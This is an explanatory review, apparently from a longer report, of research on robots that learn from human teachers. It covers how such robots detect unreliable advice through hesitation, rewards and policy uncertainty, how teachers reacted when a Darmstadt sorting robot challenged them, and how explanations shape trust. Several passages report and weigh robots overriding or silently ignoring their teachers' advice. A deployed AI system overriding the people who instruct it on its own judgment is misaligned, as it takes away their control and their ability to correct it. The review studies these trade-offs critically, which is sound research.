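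A robot can also mistake good teaching for error when it doesn't represent a feature the teacher is responding to. If a delivery cart doesn't represent what it is carrying, for example, advice to go slowly with soup and fast with towels will look inconsistent.

A robot could detect a teacher's confident mistake by comparing several teachers, since the others are less likely to make the same one. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman's *Should I Trust You?* takes this approach, estimating each adviser's reliability. A robot with only one teacher can't make this comparison.

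### What hesitation can reveal

Response time worked better when people had a reason to doubt themselves. In the second part of the colour experiment, participants found out after each attempt whether the robot had chosen the correct box, and they then took significantly longer to recommend a box than to recommend a basic step.

The clearest results came from another experiment with the same participants, in which the robot sorted containers into boxes for light, medium and heavy objects. People could see what was inside and had practised with containers full of feathers or stones. Later they also saw unfamiliar ones, such as containers with screws or a mixture of feathers and stones. The researchers had set the weight limits so that a first guess would be wrong for some of these. The median response time was 1.17 seconds for familiar containers and 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar ones.

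That difference changed the robot's estimate only slightly. The median certainty score was 0.83 for unfamiliar containers and 1.0 for familiar ones, so response time alone would have made the robot reject a typical piece of doubtful advice only 17% of the time. The scale ran from the average response time to the longest one, so a few very slow answers made most others look confident.

The facial signal was even weaker. Scherf and colleagues left out seven participants because their beards interfered with the software that tracks facial muscles. The remaining participants' faces moved slightly more when they judged unfamiliar containers, but the score based on these movements didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

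A later study, *Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche and colleagues, 2024), improved on this by combining more signals. Its 27 participants decided which of two fruits was heavier, or which of two images, shown for one second, contained more dots. A person asked the fruit questions in one round and a robot in another. After each answer, participants rated their certainty. The researchers trained a classifier on response time, facial movement, gaze, head movement and voice, and tested it on people whose data had been left out of training.

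The classifier recognised uncertainty significantly better than ten people who watched and listened to the same recordings. Participants felt less observed by the robot than by the human questioner but showed their uncertainty in similar ways with both. The method scaled each signal to its range across all of a participant's answers, so a robot using it with a new teacher would first have to see that person both sure and unsure.

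The classifier also learned to predict how certain people said they were, which isn't the same as whether they were right. Uncertain people make more mistakes on average, so hesitation is useful evidence. But a careful teacher may pause before giving excellent advice, and even a perfect detector of uncertainty would miss the mistakes of someone who has no doubts. So hesitation seems a better reason to query advice than to override it. The robot could ask a slow teacher whether they are sure, which does little harm if the advice was good.

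### When a wrong judgment can be turned around

The hindsight indicator adapts REPaIR, a filter for evaluative feedback introduced in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020). REPaIR checks each "good" or "bad" against the total reward at the end of the attempt. As in LUNAA, the robot scores the best result that followed the action on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is the reliability of a "good", and 1 minus the score is the reliability of a "bad".

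REPaIR keeps feedback if its reliability is above an upper threshold, inverts it if its reliability is below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. With one of the learning methods in the study, the upper threshold was 0.85 and the lower was 0.05. If an action's best result has a value of 0.9, a "good" has a reliability of 0.9, so the robot keeps it, and a "bad" has a reliability of 0.1, so the robot ignores it. If the action has led to the best result so far, a "bad" has a reliability of 0, so the robot counts it as a "good".

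Because the feedback has only two values, the robot can invert it and learn from a teacher who is always wrong. Action advice is harder to correct, because a robot that knows "up" is wrong in a gridworld still has three other directions to choose from.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated a robot that had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100% and added REPaIR to three existing learning methods. Each method has a setting for how heavily it relies on feedback. The researchers tested each method with REPaIR at one fixed setting and without REPaIR at ten settings. When feedback was wrong in every state, REPaIR did significantly better than seven of the ten settings for two methods and five of the ten for the third. When feedback was right in 40% of states, REPaIR beat eight of the ten settings for one method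 and all ten for the other two.

When the teacher was perfect, REPaIR did worse than five of the ten settings for one method and six of the ten for another, because it sometimes threw out correct feedback. It is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance how good the feedback will be, which is usually the case with a new teacher.

The researchers also tried REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system, which could not detect the cup whenever the arm blocked the view. The average result was better with REPaIR than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Each method had only five runs. No people gave feedback in either test, so the errors may not resemble those of human teachers.

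REPaIR also depends on a correct reward function, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues make clear. So do LUNAA's hindsight indicator and MINT-RL's comparison of advice with the Q-function. If a delivery cart's reward counts only speed, REPaIR might change a teacher's "bad" to "good" after a fast, messy delivery. A robot can use its own results to correct its teacher only on things the reward measures properly. Such a reward is easy to design for a sorting task but much harder to design for a home.

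### Whether the robot has anything better to offer

Doubtful advice may still be better than what the robot would do on its own. LUNAA can reject inconsistent advice early in training, when the Q-function is nearly empty and the robot's own choice is little better than a guess. Its self-confidence, β, doesn't prevent this because it can only make rejection more likely. It also has the same value in every state, including those the robot has hardly visited.

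Koert, Kempf and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that addresses this, LUNAA-TIP, in *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens*, the final report of a research project in Darmstadt. LUNAA-TIP also estimates how uncertain the robot's own policy is in each state. In *Can I Trust You?*, which covers the experiments in full, Kempf and colleagues compared five measures of this uncertainty and added the hesitation classifier from *Are You Sure?* to the indicators of doubtful advice.

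In simulations, estimating the policy's uncertainty sped up learning compared with the original LUNAA. The researchers then ran robot experiments with 26 people, who gave partly wrong advice because they couldn't easily see what they had to judge. The classifier helped spot unreliable advice, and the robot coped better with wrong advice than one whose self-confidence was the same in every state. The project report doesn't say how large these improvements were. Still, this is the most convincing of the Darmstadt designs, because the robot's estimate of its own competence no longer comes from a timer.

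*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction for robots that learn from corrections, estimating the robot's lack of knowledge separately from ambiguity in the teaching. Its method learned faster than others from highly ambiguous teachers, and in a user study it also improved people's experience of teaching.

That kind of evidence is rare in this research. Krening and Feigh, in *Newtonian Action Advice*, note that researchers often use simulated feedback to test algorithms meant to learn from people, and focus on learning speed rather than effects such as frustration. In the LUNAA simulations, the robot learned faster than it would have alone, even when half of the correct advice came with false signs of uncertainty. Judged by learning speed alone, a robot could override a good teacher very often and still benefit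 from the advice. But a person, unlike a simulated teacher, might stop giving advice if the robot kept ignoring it.

Neither Cruz and colleagues nor Kessler Faulkner and colleagues had human teachers who could object. In the experiment with three boxes, the robot could override its 28 teachers, but Scherf and colleagues report no measure of how the teachers felt about it. The project report on LUNAA-TIP also covers learning and detection, not people's reactions. Of the Darmstadt experiments with these algorithms, the 2020 study is the one that examined how teachers responded when the robot questioned them.

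## How did novice teachers react when a robot questioned them?

The teachers' reactions varied widely when the sorting robot in Darmstadt questioned them. Of the 20 people in the study by Koert and colleagues, eight accepted every challenge. Six refused more than 60% of theirs, and one of them refused them all. The researchers knew of no earlier experiment in which a learning robot actively questioned its teachers in a task designed to make some of their advice wrong.

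### Two tasks and two ways of teaching

Eleven of the participants had never interacted with a robot, and only one had done so more than 20 times. Seventeen were under 40. The participants used a touch screen to teach a robot named Kobo, first to finish a cocktail and then to sort objects.

For the cocktail, Kobo had to pour lemon juice and sugar into a bowl. Participants received precise instructions about this goal, and the researchers switched off the robot's challenges. In the sorting task, participants didn't know that the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense.

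Each participant taught every task in two modes, in random order. In *advice mode*, they could replace the robot's planned action with another, reject it without naming a better one, or answer "I don't know". In *feedback mode*, they had five seconds to stop the planned action but couldn't name a better one. After the robot acted, they could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or answer "I don't know".

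Each mode lasted 10 attempts in the kitchen task and 20 in the sorting task, with one object per attempt. After each attempt, the participant and the robot received feedback on whether it had succeeded. After each mode, participants wrote about how they had interacted with the robot and what they had noticed, then rated statements on a five-point scale. At the end of each task, they compared the two modes.

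In the kitchen, the robot needed a median of 5 attempts in advice mode and 5.5 in feedback mode to reach 80% of the maximum reward, compared with 111 when a simulated robot learned alone. These medians exclude one robot in advice mode and two in feedback mode that never reached 80%. Most participants therefore started the sorting task after teaching the robot successfully, and without ever having been contradicted.

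They had also shown how much they wanted to direct the robot. Feedback mode was meant for judging the robot's actions, but most people used it as a slow way to give orders. They stopped one proposal after another until the robot reached the action they wanted, and then gave that action a thumbs up. In advice mode, one participant instead let the robot make most of the choices, which slowed its learning but didn't prevent it.

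### What happened when the robot objected

In the sorting task, the robot usually began challenging participants around the tenth attempt. It used a message box to suggest the action with the highest value under its Q-function, or all the top actions if several tied, but participants could still insist on their own choice.

By this point, most participants had noticed that they didn't understand the sorting rule, so they already had a reason to doubt themselves when the robot questioned them. Teachers who still believed in their own rule might have refused more often.

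Eight people accepted every challenge, six refused most of them, and another six refused some but no more than 60%. Some participants first refused the robot's suggestions to test whether they were right, then began to accept them. This test works when there are only two boxes, because if the object goes into the participant's box and the attempt fails, the robot's box was the correct one. Accepting the suggestion would have given the same information without the failed attempt, but people may have found it more convincing to see their own choice fail.

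Most participants found the suggestions useful, and on average they disagreed that the suggestions were inappropriate, though a few thought the opposite.

Koert and colleagues quote comments that differ more than these averages suggest. One was "Me and the robot are a real team now", while another was "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". A third asked for an option to tell the robot "don't do what you think but what I want".

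That option already existed in advice mode, because the robot obeyed anyone who insisted. The complaint may have come from feedback mode, where people could stop an action but not choose one. Or the participant may have objected to giving the same order twice. If so, letting the teacher decide isn't enough to make a challenge welcome, because the teacher still has to respond to the question.

The researchers also don't explain how a challenge worked in feedback mode, since the message was written for a teacher who had named an action, not one who had only stopped one. They found no significant difference between the modes in how useful or inappropriate the suggestions seemed. But only nine people rated the two modes differently on either question, so the tests could have detected only a large difference.

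The acceptance rates partly reflect how people taught. In advice mode, the robot could challenge only advice it had received, so someone who stopped giving advice about boxes would have seen few challenges and might have accepted all of them by agreeing once or twice. Someone who kept sending orange objects to the left would have seen many more challenges and had more chances to refuse. Some participants did keep doing this even after noticing that they didn't understand the sorting.

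### Why refusing a correct challenge does harm

In both modes, the robot learned the sorting task significantly faster with human input than without it. It reached the maximum reward within 20 attempts even with the teacher who refused every challenge.

Refusals may still have done harm. To measure learning, Koert and colleagues took the robot's policy from the end of each attempt and ran it 50 times in simulation, without the teacher. The results show how well the robot would have sorted on its own, not how many objects went into the correct box while the participant was giving orders.

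Suppose that by the fifteenth attempt the robot has learned that heavy objects go on the right. It is holding a heavy object over the left box when the teacher orders it to let go. The robot challenges the order, but the teacher insists, so it drops the object in the wrong box and receives a reward of −10. Early in training it would have learned from this mistake, but its Q-function now already includes the −10, so it receives the penalty without learning anything new. The researchers point out that people who keep interfering can cause objects to be sorted incorrectly even when the robot's policy is optimal.

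This loss doesn't appear in the learning curves, and it matters more outside the laboratory. A robot that has the right policy for sorting objects doesn't help a person who stops it from using that policy.

Some refusals may have been correct, however. In advice mode, at least half of the robots needed 12 attempts or more to learn the task, so many were still learning when the challenges began. A robot might have carried several heavy objects to the left box first and then on to the right one. Its Q-function would give a positive value to going left, because that route eventually led to a reward. The direct route to the right could still have a value of zero if the robot had never tried it. The robot could then challenge a teacher who correctly advised going straight to the right box. The refusal rates combine refusals of mistaken suggestions like this one with refusals of good suggestions.

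### A robot that could look erratic

Participants also had reasons to distrust the robot that were unrelated to the wording of its message. Koert and colleagues suspect that one was the robot's exploration. As its self-confidence rose, the robot began to try new actions, which could seem random to the person watching.

Many of them were random. The exploration rule appears in Koert (2020), in *Interactive Machine Learning for Assistive Robots*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same study. When the robot used its own policy, it picked a random action with probability

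1 / √v

where v is the number of times it had visited the current state. Each attempt began in the same position, so on the sixteenth attempt the robot would still choose its first action at random about a quarter of the time. If it had picked up nine heavy objects, it would choose at random in a third of cases when deciding where to take the ninth.

This exploration became more visible as training went on, because the robot based more of its proposals on its own policy and fewer on its teacher's earlier advice. A participant might therefore see the robot correct them about one object and then propose the wrong box for the next.

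The robot could also contradict itself while its self-confidence was still rising, because it based some proposals on the teacher's earlier advice but evaluated new advice with its own Q-function. If the teacher had often chosen the left box, the robot could propose the left box on one attempt and question the same choice on the next. Withdrawing the advice after a challenge didn't fully correct this, because the published algorithm still adds a point to the action's score for that advice.

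Anyone who noticed this behaviour had good reason to be sceptical. An explanation might have helped, and so might more consistent behaviour, such as not exploring at random in states where the robot is confident enough to challenge its teacher. The study can't show which change would have helped more, because every participant taught a robot that explored at random and gave no reasons.

### Feeling less needed

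Participants felt less helpful in the sorting task than in the kitchen, both in advice mode (p = 0.006) and in feedback mode (p = 0.001). They also felt less needed in both modes (p = 0.038 and p = 0.018). Koert and colleagues link these results to the robot starting to make its own suggestions, but the two tasks also differed in several other ways.

| | Kitchen task | Sorting task |
|---|---|---|
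| **Order** | First | Second |
| **Attempts in each mode** | 10 | 20 |
| **What participants knew** | The exact goal | Not the sorting rule |
| **Challenges from the robot** | Switched off | From about the tenth attempt |

People who don't know which box is correct are less helpful, whether or not the robot points this out. The learning speeds suggest that their ratings were accurate. Human input reduced the median number of attempts from 111 to about 5 in the kitchen, but only from 16.5 to 11 or 12 in the sorting task. The targets differed (80% of the maximum reward in the kitchen and all of it in the sorting task), but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

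Tiredness could also have contributed, since everyone did the sorting task second and it had twice as many attempts. No participants taught the same sorting task to a robot that never questioned them, so the study can't show what effect the challenges themselves had.

The researchers suggest telling people which kinds of input are still useful, such as advice on the basic steps of the task. This might help regardless of what caused the low ratings, because it gives people an accurate idea of where they can contribute.

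Participants' advice about boxes may have changed between the two rounds of sorting. The median participant gave 29 pieces of input on the choice of box in the first round and 21 in the second. The median number of "I don't know" answers about boxes rose from 5 to 11.5. Neither change was statistically significant, although the first was close (p = 0.052 and p = 0.141, respectively).

Koert and colleagues suggest that people may have come to trust the robot more to find the correct box by itself. A simpler explanation is that the first round taught them they didn't know the rule, which would be a reason to give less advice about boxes even if they didn't trust the robot. We can't tell from the amount of advice whether people had gained trust in the robot or lost confidence in their own advice.

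Despite the robot's challenges, 16 of the 20 participants said after the sorting task that they would prefer advice mode in future. One chose feedback mode, and three wanted a combination. Advice mode was much faster, with a median of 802 seconds for 20 attempts compared with 1,341, so the preference may be weak evidence of how people felt about the challenges. But it does suggest that being questioned didn't discourage many of them from giving advice.

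### What the requests for reasons can show

Participants wrote in their notes that the robot should have given more reasons for its suggestions and explained its decisions. They also wanted to ask about its abilities, such as whether it could see colours or knew how much the objects weighed. Koert and colleagues conclude from this that people were especially unwilling to accept challenges when they didn't understand how the robot learned or why it made its suggestions.

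The conclusion is plausible, because the message presented the robot's alternative as better but didn't mention weight. A participant who believed in sorting by colour couldn't tell whether the robot had better evidence or was guessing too. Asking what it could sense was a sensible way to find out.

But everyone saw the same kind of message without reasons, so the missing explanation can't by itself account for why eight people accepted every challenge and six refused most of them. Differences in understanding might account for it, if some people worked out for themselves how the robot learned. The researchers didn't measure how well people understood the robot, so they can't show whether those who understood it accepted more challenges. They also don't report whether the people who asked for reasons were the ones who refused.

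Other differences between participants could explain the split just as well. Some may have cared more about staying in control, as the comment about doing "what I want" suggests. Others may have believed more firmly in a colour rule, or received a poor suggestion first. Some may also have refused the robot's suggestions first and only then mentioned the lack of reasons, to justify refusing.

The requests also mix understanding of the task with understanding of the robot. If the robot had answered that it couldn't see colours but could feel weight, it would have nearly revealed the sorting rule. Participants might then have accepted more challenges because they now understood the task, even if they still didn't know how the robot learned from rewards. A test of the researchers' conclusion would need to separate knowledge of the task, of the robot's sensors and of its learning process.

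The study provides even less evidence about trust. Participants rated how useful and appropriate the suggestions were, how well they could communicate with the robot, and how much control they felt they had, but they didn't complete a standard trust questionnaire. Accepting a challenge is a form of reliance, but by the tenth attempt many participants had no better idea of their own and had little to lose by following the robot. The results therefore can't show whether the challenges made people trust the robot more or less. Koert and colleagues caution that a sample of 20 can only indicate trends.

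No one seems to have replicated the study. Koert's dissertation reports the same 20 people and results, so it adds no independent evidence. In 2020, the researchers planned to investigate whether giving reasons would make people more willing to accept the robot's suggestions. The group's later robot experiments on unreliable advice dealt mainly with detecting it. Scherf and colleagues developed an algorithm that overrides the teacher, so the teacher has no challenge to accept or refuse.

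## Does understanding how the robot learns make people accept a challenge?

Koert and colleagues concluded that people resist challenges when they don't understand the robot, but a teacher can understand several things about it. In the sorting task, they might know that the robot learns by trying actions and keeping track of the rewards. They might know what it has learned so far, for example that it has sorted many heavy objects but only two light ones. Or they might know that it is objecting now because this object is heavy and heavy objects have earned −10 in the left box.

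These kinds of knowledge could have different effects. Knowing the reason for an objection gives the teacher evidence about which box is right. Knowing the robot's progress helps them judge which of its objections to take seriously. Knowing how it learns in general could make them accept fewer challenges, because they would realise that a suggestion might be based on one or two attempts.

Nobody in the experiments below had to accept or reject a challenge from a robot they were teaching. The experiments tested whether people understood a learner, trusted it or taught it better, so they support the claim about acceptance only indirectly.

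### How people explain a robot's learning to themselves

People readily form ideas about how an agent learns just by watching it. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) interviewed nine people in the first of its two studies, five of whom had some background in reinforcement learning. They thought aloud while watching videos of a Q-learning agent that had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Of their 264 statements, 127 were about the agent's decisions (50), its knowledge (36), its goals (23) or the way it learned (18). Some of these ideas had no basis in the algorithm, such as the idea that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

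The agent looked like an elf, and the interviewers asked what was going on in its "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it as a person. The second study therefore used a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed medicine across a table. Its 34 participants, probably the same people who described how they would help in *Teaching is a Process*, first read a short introduction to reinforcement learning. They then watched each robot at an early, middle and late stage of training and wrote 816 answers about the robots.

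Participants' estimates of how much the robots had learned closely followed the robots' real progress, but their explanations were less reliable. Most statements about the learning process mentioned feedback (81) or exploration (59), but 27 described some kind of reasoning, such as dividing the room into four quadrants. When explaining the robots' decisions, participants most often said they were based on expected outcomes (90 statements). That is partly right, since a Q-function estimates future reward. But the cleaning robot only looked up stored values, while one participant thought it calculated a path.

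A misunderstanding like this could make people more willing to accept a challenge, since they may take an objection more seriously if they think the robot reasoned about the problem than if they know it compared two stored numbers. Hilpert and colleagues didn't test this, because participants only watched and the study didn't measure trust or acceptance. Some participants still assumed that the robots reasoned after reading the short introduction, but without a group that hadn't read it, we can't tell whether it helped.

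People may also think a robot is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In one experiment, a robot's gaze made it seem to be learning, and people adapted their demonstrations to it even though its model never changed. In another, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over, but people still cared more about varying their demonstrations if it moved to a new position between them. The review is small and preliminary, but these examples show that even a wrong idea of the learner can affect how people teach.

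The Darmstadt robot had the opposite problem, because much of its learning was invisible. At first it mostly followed its teacher's earlier advice while its Q-function changed, so a teacher could have watched it obey for several attempts before it suddenly objected. That objection may have been the teacher's first sign that the robot had learned anything by itself.

Training can make people better teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices had practised and by 70% on skills they had not seen in training. These results measure how well people taught, and people can follow good guidance without understanding why it works. Better teaching would give a robot fewer reasons to object, but the results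 don't show how people respond when it does.

### Showing what the robot has learned so far

People may teach a robot better and trust it more if it communicates what it has learned, according to Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*. The effect depends on what the robot shows them. In an online experiment that Li, Hung and colleagues describe in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, 51 people trained an agent to play Tetris using only positive and negative feedback. One group saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, another saw a chart of its uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

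The agent calculated its uncertainty from the three most similar situations in which it had already received feedback:

uncertainty = 0.55 · d₁ + 0.30 · d₂ + 0.15 · d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar situation, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. Once the person gives feedback on the current situation, the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. The drop is the same whether the feedback is right or wrong, so a low uncertainty bar shows only that the agent has received feedback on similar situations.

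| Display | People | Extra feedback | Extra training time | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| **Performance** | 16 | 165% | 220% | 1,242 |
| **Uncertainty** | 19 | 390% | 128% | 645 |

Both displays led people to give significantly more feedback. Li and colleagues also state in the abstract that the performance display improved the agent's play, but neither difference in lines cleared was statistically significant (p = 0.267 for the performance display and 0.24 for the uncertainty display). They suspect that people who saw the uncertainty chart focused on lowering the bars instead of improving the agent's play. In line with this, those people spread their feedback over a wider range of situations, some of which were probably of little use for learning.

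The experiment measured engagement and teaching quality, not understanding or trust. The agent also had no basis for challenging its trainer, who was its only source of reward. But the results suggest a risk in having a sorting robot display its confidence. If the displayed confidence mainly reflects how much input the robot has received, a teacher could mistake it for evidence that the robot is right.

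A robot can also reveal what it knows through the questions it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot arm putting away dishes. It knows to stack them, but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. If one stays low and stacks the dishes while the other stays high and doesn't stack them, the robot learns a lot about height from the answer. But the person will probably think that it hasn't learned to stack. The robot avoids this if both movements end with stacked dishes.

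Their method chooses the question with the highest value of

expected information + λ · revealed knowledge

The first term is how much the robot expects to learn from the answer. The second is how strongly the question would lead the person to a correct idea of what the robot knows, assuming the person remembers only the last few questions. The setting λ determines how much the second term counts. As the robot learns the person's preferences, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the robot increasingly chooses questions that show what it has learned.

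In an online survey, 50 people saw questions that the robot had chosen purely to reveal its knowledge, and they correctly judged which preferences it was still unsure about. The researchers then ran an in-person test comparing the combined method, which sought information and revealed the robot's knowledge, with one that only sought information. Ten participants found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing. There was no significant difference in how well the robot's final behaviour matched their wishes.

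Another ten people taught a robot that the researchers had secretly prevented from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined method, participants recognised that the robot hadn't learned this but had learned where to put the cup, while with the other method they were unsure what it had learned. In a second task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but answered all twelve with the other.

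This is good evidence that people can understand a robot's progress and rely on it accordingly. Letting the robot work alone is a behavioural measure of trust, and people mostly did so after it had learned the task. But the robot was learning their preferences, so it had no grounds for telling them they were wrong. In the sorting task, a teacher may see that the robot is sure about heavy objects and still not know whether the robot is right.

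People may also learn less from watching the robot than from being told what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people demonstrate how a robot arm should carry a mug. Before each demonstration, the robot either named something it was unsure about, such as how to handle the distance to a laptop, performed the movement it had learned so far, or gave no guidance. Most people concentrated on the problem when the robot named it, but they often concentrated on the wrong thing after watching the movement.

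The robot learned better from the demonstrations that followed an explanation, but this may have been because the learning algorithm gave extra weight in that condition to the feature the robot had named. When Merker and colleagues used the same weighting for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations did not reduce people's workload, and only five participants liked them best, while five preferred to see the movement and two preferred no guidance. The robot was making a query, so participants never had to admit a mistake.

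The clearest negative result comes from *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023), in which 61 people taught a small humanoid robot three colours. The person named a colour, the robot changed the colour of its eyes, and the person told it whether this was correct. For one group, the robot also showed joy when a step was worth over 0.2 more than it had estimated, distress when it was worth over 0.2 less, and hope or fear when it expected such a difference. For a second group, it also indicated which colour it was hoping for or afraid of. For the third group, it showed no emotions.

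The emotions had no significant effect on how people taught or how fast the robot learned. Of the eight ratings of the robot and the experience, only novelty differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens think the task was unsuitable because it was so simple that people could already see what the robot knew, and because people chose every colour, so they never had to step in. People also had no reason to teach differently in response to the emotions, because they had to teach a colour whether or not the robot was afraid of it.

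These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. It didn't measure trust or acceptance, and the researchers discarded the scales closest to understanding (clarity) and trust (dependability) because people's answers were too inconsistent. Still, the study suggests that not every visible sign of learning helps. A robot that looks distressed over the left box shows its teacher that it expects a bad result, but not that the object is heavy.

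### Showing which advice the robot has rejected

An agent that also learns from its own rewards can succeed despite bad advice, and its teacher may then credit the advice. In *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022) address this by having the agent show the teacher how far it follows the advice. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to a justified challenge, because the agent reveals a real conflict between the advice and what it has learned.

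The agent learns from a combined reward:

combined reward = R(s) + z(s) · F(s)

R is the reward for the task, and F is a reward the agent derives from the person's advice. The agent learns the weight z, which determines how much the advice counts in each state.

To give advice, the person looks at pairs of images of a simulated human figure and picks the posture they prefer in each. The winners then compete with each other, as in a knockout tournament, until one posture is left. The result is a *preference tree*, with the overall winner at the top and every other posture below the one that beat it. The agent then runs its own tournament from the same starting pairs, picking the posture with the higher combined reward each time. Differences between the two trees show where the agent's preferences differ from the person's.

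Suppose an upright posture has a task reward of 3 and an advice reward of 1, and a bent posture has a task reward of 5 and an advice reward of −1. If the advice weight z is 2, the upright posture scores higher, 5 to 3, as the person wanted. If z is 0.5, the bent posture scores higher, 4.5 to 3.5. The advice still affects the combined reward then, but not enough to make the upright posture score higher. The tree therefore shows whether the agent has reversed a preference, but it doesn't show how much weight the agent gives to the advice.

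Verma and colleagues tested this on a simulated figure that was learning to walk. In one case, the advice matched the task reward exactly, and the two trees were the same. In the other, the person preferred a standing posture, which did not fit the reward for walking. The agent still learned to walk almost as well as possible, so its performance did not show that it had rejected the advice. The trees did show this, because the agent's tree favoured bent postures over straight ones.

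The researchers then showed the two trees from the bad-advice case to 20 people, who all recognised that the trees represented different preferences. After learning that the first tree represented a preference for a straight posture, 17 of the 20 agreed that the second represented a preference for a bent one. This suggests that the trees are readable, but the test was easy. The first part included no matching pair, so people who assumed that any two trees must differ would have passed it. The second question also named the correct answer.

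The study measured only understanding, not whether people trusted the agent more, agreed with it or would change their advice. The trees also couldn't have shown why the agent preferred bent postures, since they contain no information about walking. And the agent produced its tree after rejecting the advice, so it was reporting an override. To challenge the advice, it would have to show the conflict first and let the person decide.

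The Darmstadt robot could do this fairly easily, because it stores the teacher's advice and its own estimates in separate tables. Before objecting, it could show both for the current state: "Holding something heavy. Your advice: left. My results: right." This display would also show that the robot can sense weight, which some of the 2020 participants wanted to know. Unlike the preference tree, the display would give the teacher at least part of the reason for the objection.

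### Explanations that the teacher can check

A teacher who knows the learner's reason can also disagree with it. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced a method called explanatory interactive learning for systems that classify images and text. The learner picks an example, predicts the answer, and shows which parts of the example influenced its prediction. The person can then correct the answer, or correct the explanation if the learner is right for the wrong reason.

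When the person marks part of an explanation as irrelevant, the system makes copies of the example, changing that part but keeping the answer the same. A sorting robot told to "ignore the colour" could use one example of a heavy orange object to create examples of heavy objects in different colours, all of which belong on the right. In a test with clothing images that contained misleading patches, adding one altered copy per training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%.

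Those corrections came from simulated users who were always right, but an explanation also lets a mistaken teacher make the robot's reasoning worse. Many of the Darmstadt participants believed that colour mattered, so they might have "corrected" a robot that gave weight as its reason, teaching it to ignore the one feature that determined the right box.

Teso and Kersting also studied how explanations affect people's beliefs about a learner. They showed 17 students a system that was learning to classify small black-and-white images. The students knew the rule, which was that both top corners had to be white. They saw three sessions with the same images and predictions. In each, the system was wrong three times and then right twice. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the system highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to its prediction, and by the fourth image these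 were the top corners. In the third, it never settled on the top corners. The table shows how many students answered yes to each question.

| | No explanations | Explanations became correct | Explanations stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the system learn to classify correctly?** | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| **Did it learn the right rule?** | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| **Would you like to check ten more images?** | 14 | 12 | 7 |

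Since the predictions were the same each time, the explanations probably caused most of the difference. Good explanations convinced five more students that the system had learned the rule, but only two more that it could classify correctly. With bad explanations, six fewer students believed it could classify correctly than with no explanations. The sample is small, and the order of the sessions may have affected the answers. Even so, this is the best evidence here that explanations change how much people trust a learner, and that they can lower that trust when it is unwarranted.

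The students could judge the explanations because they knew the rule. A teacher in the sorting task doesn't know the rule, so "this object is heavy" may sound no better than "this object is orange". Picking up the object would confirm that it is heavy, but to find out whether weight matters, the teacher would need the robot's results, for example that all six heavy objects it put on the left were misplaced. The students had also only watched someone else teach the system, so they had no advice of their own to defend. People may judge a reason more harshly when it implies that they made a mistake.

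### When an explanation makes people accept too much

Explanations could also persuade people to accept bad suggestions. The robot in Merker and colleagues' study always named the right problem, and Teso and Kersting's students could spot a bad explanation. Neither experiment shows what people do when a robot gives a plausible reason for a wrong suggestion. The gaze experiment in Dallas and colleagues' review is some cause for concern because people responded to signs of learning that did not reflect any actual learning.

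One experiment varied whether a robot explained itself when it opposed a person's request. In *When Robots Say No* (not the paper with written scenarios), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, and their trust in it recovered better over time if it explained why it wouldn't help immediately. But the robot was refusing a request, not questioning its teacher's advice, and a rise in trust doesn't show whether people would agree with the robot more often when it was right.

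The difference matters because teachers can accept more challenges and still make worse decisions. Suppose a robot makes ten challenges in a task with two boxes, and eight of them are right. If teachers accept half of the challenges, whether right or wrong, an average of five objects end up in the correct box. If an explanation raises acceptance to 80% for both right and wrong challenges, the average rises to 6.8. If the explanation helps teachers tell them apart, so that they accept 90% of the right challenges and 20% of the wrong ones, the average is 8.8, even though overall acceptance is lower, at 76%.

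A persuasive explanation is most dangerous early in training. If only three of the ten challenges are right at that stage, raising acceptance from 50% to 80% for right and wrong challenges alike lowers the average number of correct objects from 5 to 3.8.

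## How do teachers respond to robots that ask questions or ignore advice?

A robot that doubts its teacher's advice can ask a question or silently ignore the advice instead of challenging it. Unlike a challenge, which disputes the teacher's authority, a question accepts it. If the robot silently ignores the advice, the teacher sees it doing the wrong thing but doesn't know that it disagrees.

### How a robot chooses what to ask

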